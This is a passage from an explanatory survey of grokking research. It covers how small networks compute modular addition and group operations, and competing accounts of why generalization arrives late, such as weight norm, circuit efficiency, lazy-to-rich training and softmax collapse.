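Zhong and colleagues used two measures to sort networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to the same small change in the numbers that represent a and in those that represent b. In the Pizza, only the sum of the two sets matters, so the responses match. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a share of its variation over all pairs. It is low for the Pizza, where the difference largely determines the score.

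| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| How it combines a and b | Multiplies their waves | Averages their points |
| Operation it needs | Multiplication | Absolute value |
| Difficult pairs | None in particular | Nearly opposite numbers |
| Gradient symmetricity in the example network | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance in the example network | 0.85 | 0.17 |

They also fitted both formulas to the scores of the Pizza network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. In Nanda's main network, a sum of Clock scores had accounted for 95%, so that network was probably not a Pizza network.

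To see when each algorithm appears, the researchers trained many transformers with attention ranging from fixed to ordinary. Networks with nearly ordinary attention mostly learned the Clock, and those with nearly fixed attention learned the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary to learn the Clock. At a width of 1,024, eight times that of Nanda's network, the researchers found a network that learned the Pizza even with fully ordinary attention, though it took several tries.

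Quanta Magazine reports that about 40% of the algorithms in these experiments were varieties of the Pizza or the Clock, and that the team could not decipher the rest. The paper gives lower figures. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy, 34.31% had circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

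The researchers chose the strength of attention at random for each network, so these shares are not the odds that an ordinary transformer learns something unintelligible. Their test for circles was also strict, requiring each of the four strongest directions in the embedding to follow a single wave almost perfectly. A network with two equally strong circles could fail, because the method that finds those directions can mix the two. Some of the undeciphered networks may therefore use waves as well.

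### A network with weights from a formula

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Andrey Gromov, a physicist at Meta AI and the University of Maryland, started by writing a formula for every weight of a network that does modular addition, then compared the result with trained networks. His network has one layer of neurons and no attention. Each neuron adds up its inputs and squares the total.

Neuron k receives cos(wₖa + φ) from the first number and cos(wₖb + ψ) from the second. The shifts φ and ψ are random and differ from neuron to neuron. Squaring the sum of these waves produces several new ones, including

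cos(wₖ(a+b) + φ + ψ)

The neuron adds its output to the score of each answer c with weight cos(wₖc + φ + ψ). Multiplying the output by this weight gives a term ½cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), in which the random shifts φ and ψ have cancelled. For the right answer, this term is ½ for every neuron, so the contributions add up. All the other terms keep their random shifts and largely cancel when there are many neurons. The formula is therefore an approximation that improves with width.

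Fitting a formula to trained weights always leaves a remainder, which might be noise or part of the network's method. Gromov's network has no remainder because a formula defines its weights completely. It shows that neurons can do the multiplication, the step for which Nanda's evidence was weakest, and why the waves need matching shifts.

Gromov also checked trained networks, since constructing a solution does not show that training finds the same one. Their neurons followed waves, and the output shift was close to φ + ψ, as the formula requires. The match was closer with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. The trained networks also needed fewer neurons than his formula, because their shifts were better than random ones.

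Gromov's network uses every available frequency (48 for a modulus of 97), while Nanda's transformer used five. The same weights work with ReLU neurons, but only in a wider network. Gromov had no formula for multiplication. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gave one in 2024, along with one for sums of many numbers, and found similar weights in trained networks.

### Groups and cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. Bracketing a longer combination differently must not change the result, one member must leave the others unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 5 form a group under addition modulo 6, where 0 changes nothing and 2 undoes 4.

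In the group of integers from 0 to 5 under addition modulo 6, the numbers 0 and 3 form a smaller group, or subgroup, because adding them in any combination gives 0 or 3. Adding a fixed member of the full group to every member of a subgroup gives a coset. The cosets of {0, 3} are {0, 3} itself, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The subgroup {0, 2, 4} has the cosets {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}.

Cosets can be used to add. In 4 + 5 modulo 6, 4 is in the coset {1, 4} and 5 is in {2, 5}. Any sum of a number from each of those cosets is in {0, 3}. Because 4 is even and 5 is odd, their sum is also in {1, 3, 5}. The only number in both sets is 3, which is the answer.

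### Matrices for any group

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn every finite group by a general version of the Clock. This version uses representations, which assign a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each member of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined member. For modular addition the matrices are rotations. S5 is the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Each one can be pictured as rearranging five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and a 4 × 4 matrix describes the motion.

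In their algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer c. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest when c is correct. For modular addition, the trace is 2cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), twice the Clock's score.

They tested this on a network with one hidden layer that had learned S5. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its scores: the 4 × 4 one, and a simpler one that records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Keeping only those two parts of the scores lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the 4 × 4 matrix of the product raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found similar evidence in seven groups and two types of network, one of them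 transformers. Networks with different random seeds often learned different representations of the same group.

The explanation was again weakest on the multiplication. In the neurons that handled the 4 × 4 representation, the matrix of the product accounted for only 11.3% of the variation, and most of the rest came from a and b separately. The simplest case, where each matrix is a single number, was the only one for which the researchers worked out how neurons could multiply.

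### The same networks, read as cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the S5 setup, added S6 (the 720 rearrangements of six objects), and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to a typical neuron took only a few distinct values, which depended on which coset of some subgroup the rearrangement belonged to.

One kind of neuron checks whether object 5 ends up in place 1. The rearrangements that do this form a coset of the 24 that leave object 5 where it is. The rearrangement that acts first moves object 5 to some place j, and the other one fills place 1 from some place i. Object 5 ends up in place 1 only if i and j are the same. The neuron receives these values:

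| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the rearrangement that acts first, by j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| From the other rearrangement, by i | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two values cancel exactly when i = j. The neuron's ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so a partner neuron with the signs reversed covers those. With 25 such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, the network can identify any of the 120 rearrangements of the five objects.

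The researchers trained 128 networks on S5. Removing every neuron that did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. Reversing the sign of one input dropped accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron do what a neuron and its partner do together, lowered the loss. The researchers found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, apart from the sign representation, which marks each permutation as even or odd.

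| Observation | Expected if networks multiply matrices? | Expected if networks track cosets? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores follow the traces | Yes | Yes |
| Neurons' inputs take a few values, one for each coset | No | Yes |
| Absolute values lower the loss | No | Yes |
| Each neuron keeps to a single representation | Yes | Only partly |
| Networks learn addition modulo a prime | Yes | No |

For S5, the results in the table support the coset explanation. The last row is evidence against it as a general account, because networks also learn groups with a prime number of members, such as addition modulo 113. The only subgroups of such a group are the whole group and {0}, so it has no useful cosets.

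### A combined account, with guarantees

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both sides had described real properties of the neurons. In the S5 networks they examined, each neuron used a single representation and was constant on cosets. They proved that a function has both properties only if it comes from a small set of points that the representation permutes, such as a set of five points in four-dimensional space. Each neuron in the 4 × 4 representation compares one pair of those points, so a full circuit needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons.

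This explained why networks learned another 4 × 4 representation of S5 much less often, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest set for that representation has 10 points, so its circuit needs 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested an explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had introduced this method on transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates the maximum difference between the real network's scores and the idealized ones. The real network must be right wherever the lead is larger than that difference.

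The guarantee measures how good the explanation is, because a wrong or vague explanation leaves large differences and yields a poor minimum. A small network hardly needs the guarantee for other purposes, since testing all 14,400 pairs took 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 0.75 seconds for the program.

The researchers tested their explanation on 100 networks trained on S5. Using it, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but could guarantee nothing for about half. Many of the failed networks departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as missing pairs of points, so the researchers claim to understand only about half of the networks. Using the coset explanation, they could guarantee nothing for any network. However, they had to fill gaps in that explanation with worst-case assumptions, some of which they admit may have been too harsh, and this weakens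 the result as evidence against it.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset method, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Such interventions can therefore rule out an explanation, but they give only modest support to an explanation that passes them. The same caution applies to the tests in which Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of their network.

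Gavin McCracken, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proposed a unified account of modular addition in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They loosened the idea of a coset so that it works for primes. Suppose a dial has 66 marks and the frequency is 11, so that each number n lands on mark 11n, counting around the dial. The numbers 0, 6, 12 and so on all land on the same mark and form an exact coset. With 67 marks, 6 lands one mark short of 0, and 12 lands two marks short. A neuron with this frequency responds almost equally to all three, and the researchers call such a group an approximate coset.

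In this account, each neuron narrows the answer down to one approximate coset, and combining several frequencies leaves a single number, much as two cosets did for 4 + 5. The researchers also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. By their formula, for a modulus of 113, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give at least a 50% chance that the right answer leads by 10% of its score. A modulus of 1,000 needs six. This fits the handful of frequencies in Nanda's networks.

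The researchers report that their account fits Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention, with one to four layers. It works at a more general level than the earlier accounts, and they say that very different Clock and Pizza circuits can carry out the same scheme. This reconciles the two but does not show that they are the same calculation. The account also assumes that each neuron follows a single wave, so it covers the networks that Zhong and colleagues could not decipher only if the neurons in those networks do too.

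### How much of "fully" survives

The main idea in the 2023 explanation has held up. The Clock, the Pizza and Gromov's network all represent numbers as waves, and the correct answer c scores highest because its waves line up with those for a + b. The same idea, with matrices in place of waves, extends to the scores of networks trained on other groups.

Other parts of the explanation hold only for certain networks. The number of frequencies and whether the attention heads multiply both depend on the architecture. The formula for the scores fails for networks that use the Pizza algorithm because it leaves out the distance between a and b.

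The explanation was incomplete even for the original kind of network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. It proposes that they perform numerical integration, approximating the area under a curve by adding up many thin strips. According to Wu and colleagues, this also yields bounds on a network's error that are quick to compute.

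The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents trigonometric identities as the algorithm that researchers recover from networks that have grokked modular addition. This is a fair description of narrow transformers with ordinary attention but not of networks in general, because Zhong and colleagues got a different algorithm on the same task by changing only the attention or the width.

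## Why generalization comes late, and how the delay can be shortened

In Nanda's experiments, networks that generalized at once learned nearly the same algorithm as networks that grokked, so something other than the algorithm must cause the delay. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several explanations, most of which can be tested by changing a setting that should lengthen or shorten the delay.

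### Where the network puts the numbers

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, traced the delay to how a network arranges its inputs. Their simplest network learned ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. It gives each number a position, adds the positions of the two inputs, and passes the total to a decoder, which produces the answer. Training adjusts both the positions and the decoder.

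Suppose this network has trained on 6 + 8 = 14 but not on 5 + 9. If the positions of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input and gives 14 again. If all ten numbers are evenly spaced along a line, every pair with the same sum lands on the same point, so the network can correctly add any pair whose sum appeared in training. The researchers predicted accuracy from the positions alone, and their predictions agreed closely with the measured accuracy.

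The theory also gives a minimum amount of data. Two training sums with the same answer force the network to make the totals of their positions match, which puts one constraint on the positions. Ten numbers on an evenly spaced line can start anywhere and have any spacing, so the training data has to supply the other eight constraints. There are 55 different sums, counting a + b and b + a as one, and 19 possible answers. A random 40% of the sums (22 of them) covers 13 or 14 of the answers on average. The other eight or nine sums repeat an answer and add at most one constraint each, which is barely enough. At 30%, only about five sums repeat an answer.

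Liu and colleagues predicted a threshold at about 40% from a fuller version of this argument. In their experiments, the time the networks needed to form an orderly arrangement rose steeply near that point. Their theory therefore explains why generalization takes longer with less data, at least in this small setting.

They then varied the learning rates of the positions and the decoder, along with the decoder's weight decay, and sorted the runs into four phases.

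| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Steps between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

On the resulting maps, the grokking region lay between comprehension and memorization. If the decoder learns much faster than the positions do, it can memorize the answers while the positions are still disordered. The researchers concluded that grokking seems to come from badly chosen settings. In a transformer that learned addition modulo 53, strong dropout removed the delay, and the model generalized before step 1,000.

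The theory leaves out the decoder, so the training times it predicts match real ones only roughly. The researchers also judged positions by straight-line distance, and noted that a decoder that divides the plane into wedges, like pizza slices, could generalize from a different arrangement. Zhong and colleagues later found transformers that add this way. The maps for ordinary addition relied on validation sets of only ten sums each, so a run had to get all ten right to pass 90%.

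### Jolts from the optimizer

A network that answers every training equation correctly can still lower its loss by enlarging the weights of its last layer, which makes its answers more confident. In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak, Littwin and colleagues at Apple found that these weights grow in cycles when the OpenAI team's type of transformer is trained on modular division without weight decay.

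The network fitted its training data by about step 300. Its last-layer weights then grew quickly, while the loss stayed low and the network's internal features (the numbers it computes from the input before the last layer) hardly changed. Eventually the training loss spiked, the network got some training equations wrong again, the weights stopped growing, and the features changed rapidly, after which the cycle repeated. The researchers named this the slingshot effect. In runs without weight decay, grokking happened almost only at the start of a slingshot.

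The researchers suspected the optimizer. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a weight with a tiny gradient can still move a normal distance. It adds a small constant, ε, to the divisor, which limits this amplification. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, the researchers could guarantee that an optimizer of this type settles at the bottom only if the curvature is below 2ε/μ, where μ is the learning rate. With their usual ε = 10⁻⁸ and μ = 0.001, that limit is 0.00002. For plain gradient descent, the limit is 2/μ, or 2,000.

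If this is the cause, a larger ε should prevent slingshots. In their experiments, raising ε made grokking come later, and with ε = 10⁻⁵ they saw no slingshots and the network had not generalized after 500,000 steps.

This evidence links slingshots to grokking only in networks trained without weight decay and with certain optimizers. The researchers saw no slingshots with plain stochastic gradient descent, and some of their runs had slingshots but did not grok. With weight decay, the network generalized about as well and much sooner, with no clear slingshot. They said they had no satisfactory theory of the effect and suggested that preventing uncontrolled growth of the weights may matter most.

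### Weights that start too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, three members of the group behind the theory of positions, made the size of the weights their main variable in *Omnigrok* (2022). They measured it by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They held the norm constant during each run, tried many values across runs, and plotted the final losses.

Training loss was L-shaped when plotted against weight norm. It was high for very small weights, then dropped to almost zero and stayed there. Test loss was U-shaped, with low values only in a middle band of norms. A network that starts above this band can fit its training data while staying there, because almost any norm in that region allows a perfect training score. After that, only a slow pressure such as weight decay moves the network down into the band where it generalizes.

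Weight decay shrinks the norm by a constant percentage per step, so the wait is roughly

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

where w₀ is the norm at the start, w_c is the norm at which the network generalizes, and γ is the fraction removed per step. If the weights start at twice the right size, the wait is the time they take to halve, which is about 700 steps at the OpenAI team's usual setting and about 7,000 with a tenth of that weight decay.

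In tests on a small network trained to imitate another one, the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on weight decay, while the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. The same rule held over about two orders of magnitude for the transformer that Nanda had reverse-engineered.

They could also produce grokking on ordinary data by cutting the training set and enlarging the starting weights.

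| Data | Training examples | Starting weights compared with the standard size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 instead of 60,000 | Larger (9 times in one series of runs) | The network fitted the training images quickly, and test accuracy rose much later |
| Film reviews, to sort into positive and negative | 1,000 | 6 times | The network fitted the reviews within 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000 |
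| Molecules, to predict a physical property | 200 | 3 times | Test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000 |

The effect was usually weaker than on arithmetic, and none of these networks grokked from standard starting weights, although arithmetic networks do. The researchers attributed the difference to how much accuracy depends on learning a good internal representation. With a poor one, a network still reaches about 95% accuracy on handwritten digits but does no better than chance on modular addition. An arithmetic network's weights also grow while it memorizes, which pushes their norm above the band even if it started within it. When the researchers held a transformer's norm at 0.8 times its standard starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

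The molecule runs had no weight decay, so something else must have led the network to a solution that generalized. The researchers attributed this to a built-in bias of the training process, which they did not identify. A year later, others raised a bigger difficulty by showing that networks can grok while their weight norm rises.

### Why the rule is cheaper than the memorized answers

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked why weight decay favors a network that has learned the rule over one that has memorized the answers, when both get a perfect training score. They compared how much weight each method needs. The loss pushes the network to score the right answer further above the others, while weight decay pushes the weights down. A circuit, the part of the network that carries out one method, is efficient if it produces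 a large lead for the right answer with small weights, and weight decay favors the more efficient of two circuits.

A memorizing circuit has to store every training equation, so it needs more weight as the training set grows. A circuit that computes the rule already answers new equations correctly, so it needs the same weight at any size. If memorizing takes less weight on very small sets, there must be a dataset size at which the two circuits need equal weight, which the researchers call the critical dataset size.

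Suppose a network needs 60 units of weight to implement the rule and 0.05 units to memorize each equation. These figures are invented, and the weight needed for memorizing may not grow linearly with the number of equations.

| Training equations | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the rule | Which one weight decay favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 60 | Memorizing |
| 1,200 | 60 | 60 | Neither |
| 2,400 | 120 | 60 | The rule |
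| 3,830 | 191.5 | 60 | The rule |

With 3,830 equations, as in Nanda's main run, switching from memorization to the rule would cut the weight the network needs by more than two-thirds. The network memorizes first only because it learns to do that faster. Once the rule begins to form, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the rule's circuit and weakening the memorizing one, and test accuracy rises.

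Grokking therefore needs a rule that generalizes, needs less weight than memorization and takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for the rule and one for memorized answers, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. The simulation grokked when all three conditions held. When the rule needed more weight than memorization, test loss never fell. When both tables strengthened at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss.

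They then measured how large the weights had to be to produce the same scores in real transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They trained on random answers to get networks that only memorized. To get networks that used only the rule, they trained on large shares of the table and kept those whose scores came almost entirely from the trigonometric algorithm. The memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the others did not. The required weight size varied a lot between random seeds, and at the extremes some memorizing networks needed smaller weights than those using the rule.

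### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory also led Varma and colleagues to predict two effects that nobody had reported. One, which they call ungrokking, should occur when a network that has learned the rule is trained further on a dataset below the critical size. Memorizing then becomes the more efficient method, so the network should go back to it.

They trained networks on the whole table and then continued on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the other equations fell from 100% to nearly zero, although the networks had trained on all of them before. This threshold was almost the same regardless of the strength of weight decay. The researchers had predicted this too, because stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more but does not change which one it penalizes less. They saw ungrokking on nine other tasks, and for most of these the threshold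 again did not depend on weight decay.

Networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers had only removed examples. This makes ungrokking the best evidence for the theory, since an account that only explains how a network stops memorizing doesn't explain why it would start again.

The other expected effect was semi-grokking. Near the critical size the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of them and only partly generalize. The researchers trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 equations. At least six clearly ended with middling accuracy, one of them at 83%. Others stalled for a while, including one trained on 1,532 equations that reached 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%. The researchers guess that many of the semi-grokked networks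 would have generalized fully with more training.

The critical size is also less definite than the example above suggests. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 equations, while networks that had first learned the whole table kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the idea of a critical size oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

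Varma and colleagues' theory relies on weight decay, but the OpenAI team's million-step division run grokked without it. They suggest that gradient descent has its own, weaker preference for efficient circuits, which could explain this. They leave open why the rule takes longer to learn, so their theory explains why the network eventually switches to it but not how long the delay lasts.

Experiments with wrong training answers support the idea that weight decay removes memorized answers. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), Doshi and colleagues found that networks can memorize the wrong answers and still solve all the unseen equations. They could identify the neurons that did the memorizing, and removing those neurons lowered accuracy on the wrong answers and raised it on the rest. With weight decay or dropout, the networks grokked first and forgot the wrong answers later, so training accuracy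 fell suddenly from 100% to the share of training answers that were correct.

### From fixed to changing features

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports grokking that accounts based on shrinking weights cannot explain. In one example, a network with 100 neurons learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the table, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm increased. The task is much easier than the OpenAI team's, but it is enough for a counterexample. Slingshots could not be the cause either, since they need an optimizer such as Adam.

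Their explanation starts from the fact that a network can sometimes fit its training data by changing each weight very little. In that case, the output is close to a straight-line approximation around the starting weights w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here x is the input, and the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how a small change in each weight affects the output. These gradients act as fixed features of the input, and training only changes how the model combines them. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

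Kumar and colleagues proposed that a network groks if it first fits its training data with the features it started with, and then learns better ones. They studied this in a task where the answer depends on the square of the input's component along one hidden direction among D dimensions. A network needs on the order of D² examples if its features are fixed, but only on the order of D if it can learn them. For 100 dimensions, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constant factors. With a training set between these sizes, a lazy network, whose features barely change at first, can fit the examples but does badly on new ones until its features turn toward the hidden direction.

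To control this, the researchers multiplied the network's output by a constant, α. If α is large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so the features barely change and training is called lazy. A larger α lengthened the delay, and a small α removed it. They eliminated grokking on the handwritten digits from *Omnigrok* without changing the size of the starting weights, which suggests that large weights had caused the delay by making training lazy. In Nanda's transformer, the delay almost disappeared at α = 0.15.

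A network's initial features also affect whether and when it generalizes. The researchers built training labels that fitted these features well, moderately or badly. The network generalized at once on the labels that fitted well, grokked on those that fitted moderately, and never generalized on those that fitted badly. In their account, dataset size matters for the same reason, since grokking needs enough data for the network to learn the right features but too little for the initial ones to suffice.

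Mathematicians have since proved parts of this picture. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that grokking occurs in several setups with large starting weights and small weight decay. The early phase of training favors solutions that overfit, and the late phase corrects this. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift toward the rich one. In this account, weight decay can trigger or speed up the change, which usually comes later and less sharply without it.

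This explanation covers more cases than the others, including training with and without weight decay. But Kumar and colleagues give no formula for the time or the number of examples a network needs to generalize, and they say that grokking with optimizers like Adam remains poorly understood. They also do not explain why arithmetic tasks would put an ordinary network into lazy training.

### When the computer rounds the loss to zero

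Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that rounding prevents many networks from grokking without weight decay.

To turn scores into probabilities, the computer raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, a calculation called softmax. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. So if the right answer's score is more than about 16 points above every other score, the other answers no longer affect the sum. The computer then gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly 0, and training on that equation no longer raises the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Training can still make small corrections to the wrong answers' scores, but they showed that losing the upward push on right answers is enough to stop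 generalization.

Networks tend toward this state because, after reaching 100% training accuracy, they lower the loss mostly by scaling up all the scores, usually by enlarging the weights. This makes the network more confident without changing its answers, and it takes up training steps that could have improved the features.

The researchers trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough data, test accuracy rose until the collapse set in. In 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, the collapse came later and the networks generalized further before it. With only 40% of the table, the collapse came before any progress on the test equations, even in 64-bit arithmetic. These results fit the earlier evidence that the OpenAI team's division network grokked without weight decay on half of its table, while Nanda's addition network did not on 30%.

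They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly with the score, so that no answer disappears from the sum. With this change, called StableMax, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked without weight decay, as did networks trained on sparse parity and on 200 images of handwritten digits. Their weight norms rose substantially while they generalized, which is further evidence that grokking does not require shrinking weights.

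StableMax allows a network to grok but does not remove the delay. To remove it, the researchers wrote an optimizer, ⊥Grad, which discards the part of each update that only scales up the scores. Networks trained with ⊥Grad on addition modulo 113 generalized quickly, without the long stretch of memorization.

Researchers also removed the delay by changing only the input. They represented each of the 113 numbers with a random code of 14 binary digits instead of its own symbol. This made the equations harder to memorize, and training and test accuracy rose together. The delay therefore depends partly on how the numbers are encoded, and networks can learn modular addition without grokking.

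Rounding explains why some networks stop learning, but it cannot be the general cause of the delay. Kumar and colleagues trained many of their networks on mean squared error, which involves no softmax, and those networks still grokked.

Some cases of grokking fit almost none of these explanations. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between examples and have no circuits or layers of features. According to the paper, no theory at the time could explain this.

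### The link to double descent

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, proposed that grokking and double descent both occur because a network learns different patterns at different speeds. In their account, a network first picks up rules of thumb, then memorizes details of its training set, and finally learns the slow patterns that generalize best.

Rules of thumb work fairly well on images, which would explain the early rise in test accuracy in double descent. They barely help on modular arithmetic, where that rise almost disappears. Davies and colleagues still found a small double descent on modular division, visible when accuracy is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

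*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) extends the competition between circuits to model size. If the training set is small enough, generalization follows a double-descent curve as model size increases. It improves at first, worsens as the model gains room to memorize, and improves again once the model is large enough to grok. With more data, performance rises steadily with model size.

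*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) compares double descent and grokking by estimating how many parameters a network effectively uses on training inputs and on test inputs. In both effects, the late improvement on test data coincided with a gap opening between the two estimates.

These accounts make it likely that grokking and double descent are related, but they don't prove a common cause. A framework with several kinds of pattern and an adjustable speed for each can reproduce many learning curves, so fitting both phenomena is weak evidence. The researchers have also not used the link to predict anything as unexpected as ungrokking. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026), which surveys such attempts, concludes that the mechanism behind deep double descent is still not fully understood.

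### Methods that speed up grokking

Each explanation suggests a way to shorten the delay, and since 2024 researchers have published many methods for doing so. One of the best known is *Grokfast*, in which Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) treat the updates to each weight as a signal over time, with a part that changes quickly and a part that changes slowly. They associate the fast part with memorization and the slow part with generalization. Their method amplifies the slow part, which takes a few lines of code, and they report that grokking came more than 50 times sooner. They also applied it to tasks with images, language and graphs.

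Other methods act on the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each input. *GrokTransfer* (2025) starts a network with embeddings from another, already trained network. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) penalizes the size of these internal numbers and reports speedups of up to 6 times. Its tests included a language-model-style transformer with 10 million weights, much larger than the networks in most of this research.

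*How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports that changing the number of dimensions a network's representations effectively use sped up generalization by up to 52 times. Stronger versions of the intervention delayed or prevented generalization. The effective number of dimensions also consistently changed before the network generalized.

Large speedups are hard to compare because each is measured against an unmodified run, which can be slow because of its settings. According to the rule in *Omnigrok*, a tenfold increase in weight decay makes a network generalize about ten times sooner, within limits. A modified run that generalizes 50 times sooner than one with weak weight decay may therefore be no faster than an unmodified run with well-chosen settings.

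*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) directly compares its own method, GrokAlign, with Grokfast and with the optimizer by Prieto and colleagues. In tests on four tasks, including modular addition and handwritten digits, GrokAlign gave the largest speedup. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

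Combining methods can also backfire. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) speeds up grokking with an extra loss that shapes the representations. On its own, the extra loss also inflated the weights, and 6 of 20 runs stalled. With the weight norm held down, none of 40 runs stalled, and lower norms gave larger speedups. Adding Grokfast at its standard strength made all ten runs stall. At a tenth of that strength, five of ten grokked, no faster than without Grokfast. The researchers attribute this to Grokfast's strength having been chosen for a different kind of loss. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) reports a 960-run experiment on such interactions in modular arithmetic.

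### Where the explanations agree

Explanations of the delay differ, but researchers working from each one could change the delay's length by adjusting a setting. The settings they used were weight decay, dropout, the size of the starting weights, the scale of the output, the constant ε in Adam, the amount of data and the encoding of the inputs. In each case, the network can fit its training data quickly, but another process it needs in order to generalize is slow. A setting that slows memorization or speeds up the other process shortens the delay.

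Pearce and colleagues at Google trained over a thousand small networks on a version of sparse parity, nine for each combination of settings. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorized. With more, they memorized and later generalized, and with more still they generalized straight away. With too much, they learned nothing. Grokking also disappeared when the model size or the amount of data wasn't right.

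*Position* (2025), which argues for studying simplified linear models first, treats grokking as a special case of bad initialization. That fits the experiments on handwritten digits and film reviews, where researchers had to enlarge the starting weights to delay generalization. It fits the arithmetic experiments less well, because those networks grokked from ordinary starting weights, and a researcher could not have recognized the settings as bad without already knowing that the network could generalize.

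The main dispute is over what role the size of the weights plays. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the link between weight norm and grokking as widely observed but the norm's causal role as unclear. Some networks grokked while their norm rose, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink. Weight decay still shortens the delay in most experiments, probably because it pushes a network away from memorized answers and toward learning new features.

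Researchers can predict the delay from the settings only in simplified problems. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes one in which the starting weights, signal strength, regularization (penalties such as weight decay) and ratio of examples to dimensions together determine whether and when a model groks. Even there, if the model has barely enough capacity to fit its training data, leftover noise can keep test accuracy low long after the model has learned the right feature. Two networks with similar learning curves can therefore generalize late for different reasons.

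## When running past the planned endpoint pays

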